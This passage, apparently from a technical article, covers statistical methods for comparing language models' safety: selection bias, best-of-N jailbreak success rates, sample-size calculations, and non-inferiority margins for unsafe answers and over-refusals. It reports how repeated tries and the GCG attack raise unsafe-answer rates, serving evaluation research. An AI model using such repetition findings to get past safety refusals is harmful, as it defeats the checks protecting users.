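As with other choices made after seeing the data, the simplest remedy is to split the requests at random, pick the worst wording on one half, and estimate its unsafe rate on the other. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen wording, but halving the requests raises its standard error from 2.5 to 3.5 points when the rate is 14%. The chosen wording may also not be the true worst one, so the estimate tends to understate the worst-wording rate.

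Averaging over many random splits of the data makes the result depend less on any one split. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts tuned to raise a model's score. On mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score on the data used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, while the paper's method, SIREN, stayed within 0.2 points.

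Part of that difference comes from how SIREN defines the reference. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is set to 1, rather than selecting one candidate. For A's five unsafe rates, these weights are nearly equal and would give 12.02%, close to the plain average. A smaller $\tau$ would concentrate the weight on the worst wording, but that brings back the problem with ties. In one SIREN simulation with nearly equal candidates, nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 89.8% of the time when a single candidate was selected, compared with at least 93.7% for the smooth weights.

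Simultaneous intervals don't require splitting the data. If every wording's interval contains its true rate, the true worst rate is at least as high as the highest lower limit. This guarantee depends on all five lower limits, so they need the Bonferroni correction. The upper limits don't, because the truly worst wording's 95% interval has only a 2.5% chance of ending below its true rate, and the highest of the five upper limits is at least as high as that interval's. For A, this gives a 95% interval of 8.8% to 19.5% for the worst-wording rate. To show that no tested wording's failure rate exceeds a threshold, a developer can therefore compare the highest uncorrected upper limit with that threshold.

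### Correcting the winner's curse

Statisticians call the overstatement of a selected result the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it for models at the top of public rankings. Their method carries over to wordings that share the same requests, though they didn't test it on any:

1. Draw $m$ requests with replacement from the $N$ in the study, where $m$ is $N^{0.9}$ rounded down. For 200 requests, $m$ is 117.
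2. Find the wording with the highest unsafe rate in this smaller sample.
3. Record how much higher its rate is there than in the full data.
4. Repeat several thousand times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to return to the noise level of the full study.
5. Subtract the result from the observed worst-wording rate.

Noise in the smaller sample is large compared with the accidental differences in the full data, so wordings with the same true failure rate are again nearly equally likely to come out worst. In the example with five true rates of 10%, the expected overstatement is 2.5 points. The ordinary bootstrap would remove about 1.7 of those points, and this version would remove about 2.0.

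Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated rankings of 173 coding systems, whose true scores they knew. The table shows the results for the top-ranked system.

| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Partial pooling | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller resamples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
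| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Splitting left the least bias, but its correction varied more from one data set to the next. Partial pooling did poorly here, probably because the 173 systems differed so widely that the common distribution hardly pulled the top scores toward the average. It could do better with five similar wordings. On 14 real benchmarks, the team chose the leader on half the tasks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The team warns that it can overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise, which may well be true of A's wordings.

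Choosing a defence for its effect on the worst case involves two selections, one of the defence and one of the worst case. Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, where they judged instructions for text classifiers by accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. On a set of online comments about eight identity groups, the best of 36 instructions raised that accuracy by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting instruction, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. For a typical instruction, the worst group remained the worst in only 47% of bootstrap resamples.

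The second selection can also understate a real improvement. In a test with six languages, one instruction raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but worst-case accuracy rose by only 2.4 points because German became the worst. Similarly, if the developer of model A fixed every failure in the second wording, the worst-wording rate would fall only from 14% to 12.5%, the rate in the fourth wording. The any-wording rate would fall from 28% to 22%. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the change in the initially worst group alongside the change in the minimum. Here, it would help to report the change in the initially worst wording alongside the change in the worst-wording rate.

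### Many tries at the same request

Attackers can also repeat a request, with or without rewording it. If every request has a 2% chance of an unsafe answer on each independent try, the share that fails at least once in 50 tries is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 63.6%. If half the requests never fail and the other half fail 4% of the time, the average on one try is still 2%, but the share after 50 tries is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.96^{50})$, or 43.5%, and it can never exceed 50%. For a given average, the share is highest when every request is equally likely to fail, so putting a model's average rate into the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ gives an upper bound, often a very loose one.

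An experiment on Llama 2 by Chouldechova and colleagues shows the effect of this spread. Under most of the 49 sampling settings they tried, about 20% of single responses were unsafe. Settings that made answers more varied raised the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in 49, because more requests moved from practically no chance of failure to a small one. In a separate test, repeating 160 unaltered requests produced an unsafe answer to 83% of them within 50 tries. An earlier study had reported 88% for the strongest of 17 attacks, also with about 50 tries, but had compared it with a baseline of one try per request. Although the two studies used different judges, much of the attack's apparent advantage may have come from the number of tries.

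False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that never gave harmful help would still have a 63.6% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 tries.

### Forecasting rates over many tries

Running every request 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to forecast the result from fewer runs. The obvious method treats each request's observed share of unsafe answers as its true probability of failure. This method predicts too few failures because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 runs will never fail.

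Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They fit both to the number of failures per request. If $R_n$ is the share of requests that failed at least once in $n$ tries, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

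$$R_N \approx 1 - (1 - R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A small $\alpha$ means many requests have a failure probability close to zero, so the share that has never failed shrinks slowly. If 60% of requests have failed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%.

Feng and colleagues checked forecasts made from 100 tries against the results of 1,000, using 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. The forecasts were off by 1.7 points on average and 6 at most, while the obvious method was off by 12.0 on average. They also found that one attack method was less successful than another on a single try but more successful by the 15th, so rankings can reverse as the number of tries grows.

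Their simplest confidence interval allows for uncertainty in $\alpha$ but treats $R_n$ as exactly known. With 159 requests and a rate of 60%, the standard error of $R_n$ is about 4 points, which adds 1.5 points to the uncertainty at 1,000 tries in the example above. Resampling whole requests and refitting each time would account for uncertainty in both $\alpha$ and $R_n$.

The Beta distribution also assumes that every request can fail, so the forecast share of requests that fail at least once always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If half the requests never failed and half failed 4% of the time, a fit to 100 tries would forecast a share of more than 80% for 1,000 tries, when the true share is 50%. Researchers can look for this error without collecting more data by fitting the first 50 tries and forecasting the share for all 100. In this example, the forecast would be around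 60% and the observed share about 49%.

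## Sample size, power and claims of no difference

On the original wording, A and B disagreed on 22 of 200 requests, and the 5-point gap between them was only just significant. If the true gap is 5 points, a repeat with 200 new requests would give a significant result only 58% of the time.

That percentage is the power of the study, the probability that it gives a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest detectable difference is the true difference at which a study reaches 80% power. For 200 requests like these, it is about 6.5 points.

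### How many requests a comparison needs

For a paired comparison, Miller gives the required number of independent requests as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect. For a threshold of 0.05, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, the number of standard errors a result must be from zero to count as significant. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84, because the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that point for 80% of results to be significant. The true gap therefore has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and the square of that number before rounding is about 7.85.

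The second bracket is the variance for one request. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the models' failure probabilities varies across requests. The other two terms come from the randomness of single responses, and they shrink as the numbers of responses per prompt, $K_A$ and $K_B$, increase. With one response per prompt and yes-or-no labels, the whole bracket is the share of discordant pairs minus the squared gap. If the models disagree on 11% of requests and the true gap is 5 points, then

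$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.11 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 340$$

Power of 90% would take about 450 requests. Keeping 80% power after a Bonferroni correction for five wordings would take about 500.

| Gap to detect (points) | 5% of pairs discordant | 11% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 340 | 620 |
| 3 | 430 | 950 | 1,740 |
| 2 | 970 | 2,150 | 3,920 |
| 1 | 3,920 | 8,630 | 15,690 |

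Miller's advice that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions comes from the same formula. He calculated that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, but he used the incorrect variance from his worked example of pairing. The correct variance gives about 730. Safety data with 11% discordant pairs would require 950 questions, so his advice is about right for such data.

Low power also distorts significant results. If the true gap were 2 points, about 14% of studies with 200 requests would find a significant difference. Those that found it in the right direction would report an average gap of 5.8 points, because estimates close to 2 points wouldn't be significant.

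### Why disagreements matter more than requests

The 340 requests would produce about 37 discordant pairs. Suppose both models failed a tenth as often, with unsafe rates of 1.2% and 0.7% and disagreements on 1.1% of requests. Detecting that gap would take about 3,450 requests, which would produce about 38 discordant pairs. The test needs ten times as many requests but almost the same number of disagreements, because requests on which the models agree don't show which model is less safe.

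If two models disagree on very few requests, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. Five discordant pairs in which the same model fails each time give an exact McNemar p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. If an old model fails on 0.5% of requests and its replacement never fails, researchers need about 1,600 requests for an 80% chance of seeing at least six failures, whereas they should expect only one failure in 200 requests.

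Researchers seldom know the share of discordant pairs in advance, and they can't calculate it from two published unsafe rates alone. With rates of 12% and 7%, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 19%, so the required number of requests ranges from about 150 to 590. If the two models failed independently, the study would need about 540 requests, which is also the number each model would need if the two answered separate sets. A pilot with both models is the best way to narrow the range, though a pilot of 50 requests would contain only five or six discordant pairs and give a rough estimate.

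### Dividing a budget

Suppose the researchers can collect 1,000 responses from each model. The table uses the variances estimated earlier for A and B, split into requests, wordings and a remainder. It assumes half of the remainder comes from the randomness of single responses and that all requests share the same templates.

| Requests | Wordings | Responses per prompt | Standard error, these wordings (points) | Standard error, new wordings (points) |
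|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 2.28 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.94 |
| 333 | 3 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 2.17 | 2.95 |

For a conclusion about fixed wordings, adding new requests is always better than repeating the same ones in more wordings, if new requests are no harder to obtain. For a conclusion about wordings in general, the best number of templates is $(\sigma_T/\sigma_R)\sqrt N$, where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the gap across templates and across requests, and $N$ is the number of prompts. That gives 2.6 templates for the 1,000 prompts here and about eight for 10,000. If each request gets its own newly generated paraphrase, 1,000 requests in one wording each are best for both kinds of conclusion.

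In practice a new request does cost extra, because someone has to write it and check that it is really harmful. Let $c$ be the cost of a new request divided by the cost of putting an existing request to both models in one more wording. For a conclusion about fixed wordings, the most efficient number of wordings per request is

$$m = \sqrt{c \times \sigma_E^2/\sigma_R^2}$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of the remainder. For A and B the two variances are nearly equal, so five wordings are right if a new request costs about 24 times as much as another wording. That is believable when experts write the requests and software writes the paraphrases. It is hard to believe when people also have to check each paraphrase.

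With 200 requests, collecting five responses per prompt gives a larger standard error than using five wordings, for either kind of conclusion, because repeated responses average out only one source of variation. Repeated responses make more sense when the number of requests is fixed, as in a public benchmark, and the models' answers to the same prompt vary widely. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. These calculations are all for averages, so a study of any-wording rates needs many wordings even if that makes its average less precise.

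### Planning from earlier results

Variance estimates from one set of requests might not predict a test's precision on another. Qiu checked this in November 2026 on GSM-Symbolic, the collection of mathematics templates. Pilot data from 15 original questions predicted that scores on 100 problems would vary 3.49 times as much if the problems came from ten templates instead of 100. On questions outside the pilot, the measured ratio was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 random divisions of the data, and the errors in predictions from single divisions ranged from −13% to +16%.

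The ordinary design effect predicted a ratio of only 2.77. The more accurate prediction accounted for the limited number of templates. Results vary less when a test draws 40 of the 85 templates available at one level of difficulty, as the 100-template test did, than when it draws from an unlimited supply. That adjustment is correct for estimating a model's score on the whole pool. A team that draws 200 requests from a public set of 370, but wants to know about harmful requests in general, should use the ordinary formula.

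In Qiu's worked example, a team wants the score on 100 problems to have a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Using 50 templates with two variants each meets this target, but using 20 templates with five variants each doesn't. If only 20 templates were available, increasing the variants of each from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

A pilot can take more model calls than the study it is meant to plan. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 calls, while one 100-problem evaluation took 1,600. Reusing results from earlier models takes no new calls. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the public results of ten systems predicted the effect of concentrating tasks in fewer repositories to within 3% for a typical other system, provided the test used at least two repositories. Results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. Forty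 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Both benchmarks test ability rather than safety, and Qiu planned for the precision of single scores rather than of differences between models. A safety team would have to estimate the correlation from paired differences between earlier models on its own requests, but the next pair of models may differ in other ways.

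### Are jailbreak data sets too small?

Beyer and colleagues argue that the data sets used to test safety are often too small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Many studies use only part of a data set, and Beyer and colleagues cite papers with as few as 40 or 50 prompts. They also calculate that key results in a 2024 OpenAI paper would have been inconclusive if it had used only public data sets.

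Suppose two attacks each succeed about half the time, and their results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5. According to the formula for power, the smallest detectable difference is about 22 percentage points with 40 prompts, 14 with 100 and 6 with 500. So 40 prompts are enough to show that one attack works far better than another, but rarely enough to rank two effective ones.

The samples are small mainly because the attacks take so much compute. GCG, a widely used attack that searches for a string of text to add to a prompt, runs the target model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues accept that small samples can serve as a proof of concept. But they point out that when researchers select their own prompts, everyone who wants to compare a new method with theirs must rerun the old methods on the same selection. They would prefer full data sets,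 or small subsets that the creators of a data set define in advance.

Testing more prompts won't correct for differences in experimental setup. The success rate of the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the template that formats the conversation and the precision of the model's arithmetic. If two teams choose these details differently, a larger set of prompts will only make their estimate of the resulting false gap more precise.

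### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a developer wants to replace model B with model A, and A really is 5 points less safe. With 50 requests, the developer has an 81% chance of finding no significant difference. With 200 requests the chance is 42%, and with 1,000 it is well below 1%. If the developer treats a non-significant result as a pass, testing on fewer requests therefore makes A more likely to pass.

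A non-inferiority test removes that advantage by reversing the null hypothesis. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. For language models, the null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least some margin $\Delta$, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject it. The developer fixes $\Delta$ before seeing the data, calculates the 95% interval for the new model's unsafe rate minus the old one's, and claims non-inferiority only if the upper limit is below $\Delta$.

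If the models are in fact equally safe and disagree on 11% of requests, the number of requests needed for 80% power with a margin of 2 points is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.11}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}160$$

That is more than six times the number needed to detect a 5-point gap. The number depends heavily on the true difference. About 960 requests are enough if the new model is 1 point safer, but 8,630 are needed if it is 1 point less safe, which is still inside the margin. Using five wordings of each request lowers the number of requests but raises the number of prompts. With correlations like those for A and B, the test would need about 1,400 requests, or 7,000 prompts.

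An equivalence test requires both ends of the interval to lie inside the margin, from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$. Researchers usually run it as two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, which is the same as checking a 90% interval. *SafeStart* did this with a 3-point margin. With a 2-point margin, the test needs about 2,360 requests. Equivalence tests suit claims that a technical change leaves behaviour unchanged. For a claim that a new model is as safe as the old one, a non-inferiority test is a better match because it is fine for the new model to be safer.

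These results show how the conclusions can differ with a 2-point margin:

| Comparison | 95% interval for the worsening (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal observed rates, 2,160 requests | −1.4 to 1.4 | Not worse by 2 points or more |
| Equal observed rates, 200 requests | −4.6 to 4.6 | Undecided |
| Accuracy of the cheaper version of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 to 1.2 | Worse, but by less than 2 points |
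| A as a replacement for B, original wording | 0.5 to 9.5 | Worse, possibly by much more than 2 points |

The result in the third row is both significantly worse and non-inferior. These findings are compatible, but a developer who reported only non-inferiority would be omitting that the result is significantly worse.

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both models makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because it shrinks the measured gap between them. If the judge catches half of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, a true increase of 4 percentage points in unsafe answers is measured as about 1.9 points. The margin should therefore apply to the gap after correction for the judge's errors, with an interval that includes the uncertainty of the correction.

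Easy requests have a similar effect. Suppose someone starts with the 200 requests in the original wording and adds 800 that both models always refuse. The gap between A and B falls from 5 points to 1, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9, and A now passes as a replacement for B. A margin therefore means little unless the developer also fixes the set of requests.

### Who sets the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, so it can't be derived from statistics alone. In drug trials, the company normally proposes a margin and the regulator can reject it. A developer that tests its own language model has an incentive to choose a wide margin, because doubling the margin cuts the required number of requests by three quarters. Publishing the margin before the test prevents the developer from fitting it to the result, but the margin may still be too wide. If the developer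 also publishes the interval, readers can apply a stricter margin.

A margin of 2 percentage points can be a small or a very large concession, depending on the harm involved and the old model's unsafe rate. For every million harmful requests, it allows 20,000 more unsafe answers, which are more serious if they concern nerve agents than song lyrics. If the old model's unsafe rate was 8%, the margin allows a quarter more failures, but if it was 0.5%, the margin allows five times as many. A margin on the ratio of the two rates avoids this problem but can require a large sample. To rule out a 50% increase on a rate of 0.5%, with the models disagreeing on 0.8% of requests, a developer would need about 10,000 requests. For the most dangerous topics, where the old model may never have failed, an upper limit on the new model's unsafe rate is easier to interpret than any comparison.

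If each new version is compared only with the one before it and may be up to 2 points worse, the fifth new version can be nearly 10 points worse than the original model. Comparing every version with the same early model prevents this, as long as that model remains available.

Unsafe answers and over-refusals need separate margins, because a developer can nearly always reduce one by accepting more of the other. With a single combined score, a model could offset many more refusals of harmless medical questions with a few more refusals of harmful requests, and the reverse trade would also pass. The two failures affect different people, so there is no reason for the margins to be equal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a trade. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose cybersecurity filters that it knew would block some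 harmless uses.

The new model must pass both tests to support a claim that it is acceptable on both counts. Neither test needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that is unacceptable on either count has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that count. Requiring both passes lowers power. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising each test's power to 90% brings the joint figure to 81%. This takes about 2,900 harmful requests and, if the models disagree as often on harmless requests, about 2,900 of those too.

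Public data sets for over-refusal are much smaller than that. XSTest's 250 safe prompts could support a margin of about 6 points. Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or using CoCoNot, a newer collection. CoCoNot's 1,306 similar prompts would reduce the margin to about 2.6 points. They see over-refusal as the easier half of the problem, because each prompt needs only one response and no attack.

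### What official and company guidance recommends

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. This standard is easy to meet, because the newer of two equally safe models will score better nearly half the time. A non-inferiority test, by contrast, requires enough data to rule out a serious worsening but accepts a slightly lower score.

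*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an official standard. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and it wrote the document for outside organisations that test models. *Best Practice* recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items. It also recommends running several trials per item, documenting how many, and reporting results with standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. It also advises evaluators to check automated judges against human labels on a representative sample.

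That covers much of what a safety comparison needs, but the document is mainly about tests of ability. Its scope excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. It therefore sets no margin for calling two models equally safe, and evaluators have to work out for themselves whether their intervals should be paired or clustered.

One of the network's rules of thumb would also remove most of a small study's power. For evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best from a model, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. A study with 200 requests would then have at most 60 for the final result, which gives a 22% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. However, the network says that these percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of items matters more. A comparison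 that uses fixed prompts doesn't need a tuning set.

*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers seeking grants to study how AI affects users' wellbeing, suggests at least 1,000 distinct test items when each is a single question and answer, and at least 100 when each is a complex conversation. It also recommends averaging several attempts, measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and including cases of different severity so that results can be broken down.

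With 11% discordant pairs and one response per item, 1,000 items are enough to rule out a worsening of about 3 points between two equally safe models, and 100 items can rule out about 9. Splitting the 1,000 items equally across five severity levels raises the smallest worsening that can be ruled out to between 6 and 7 points for each level. Splitting them equally between harmful compliance and over-refusal raises it to a little over 4 points for each.
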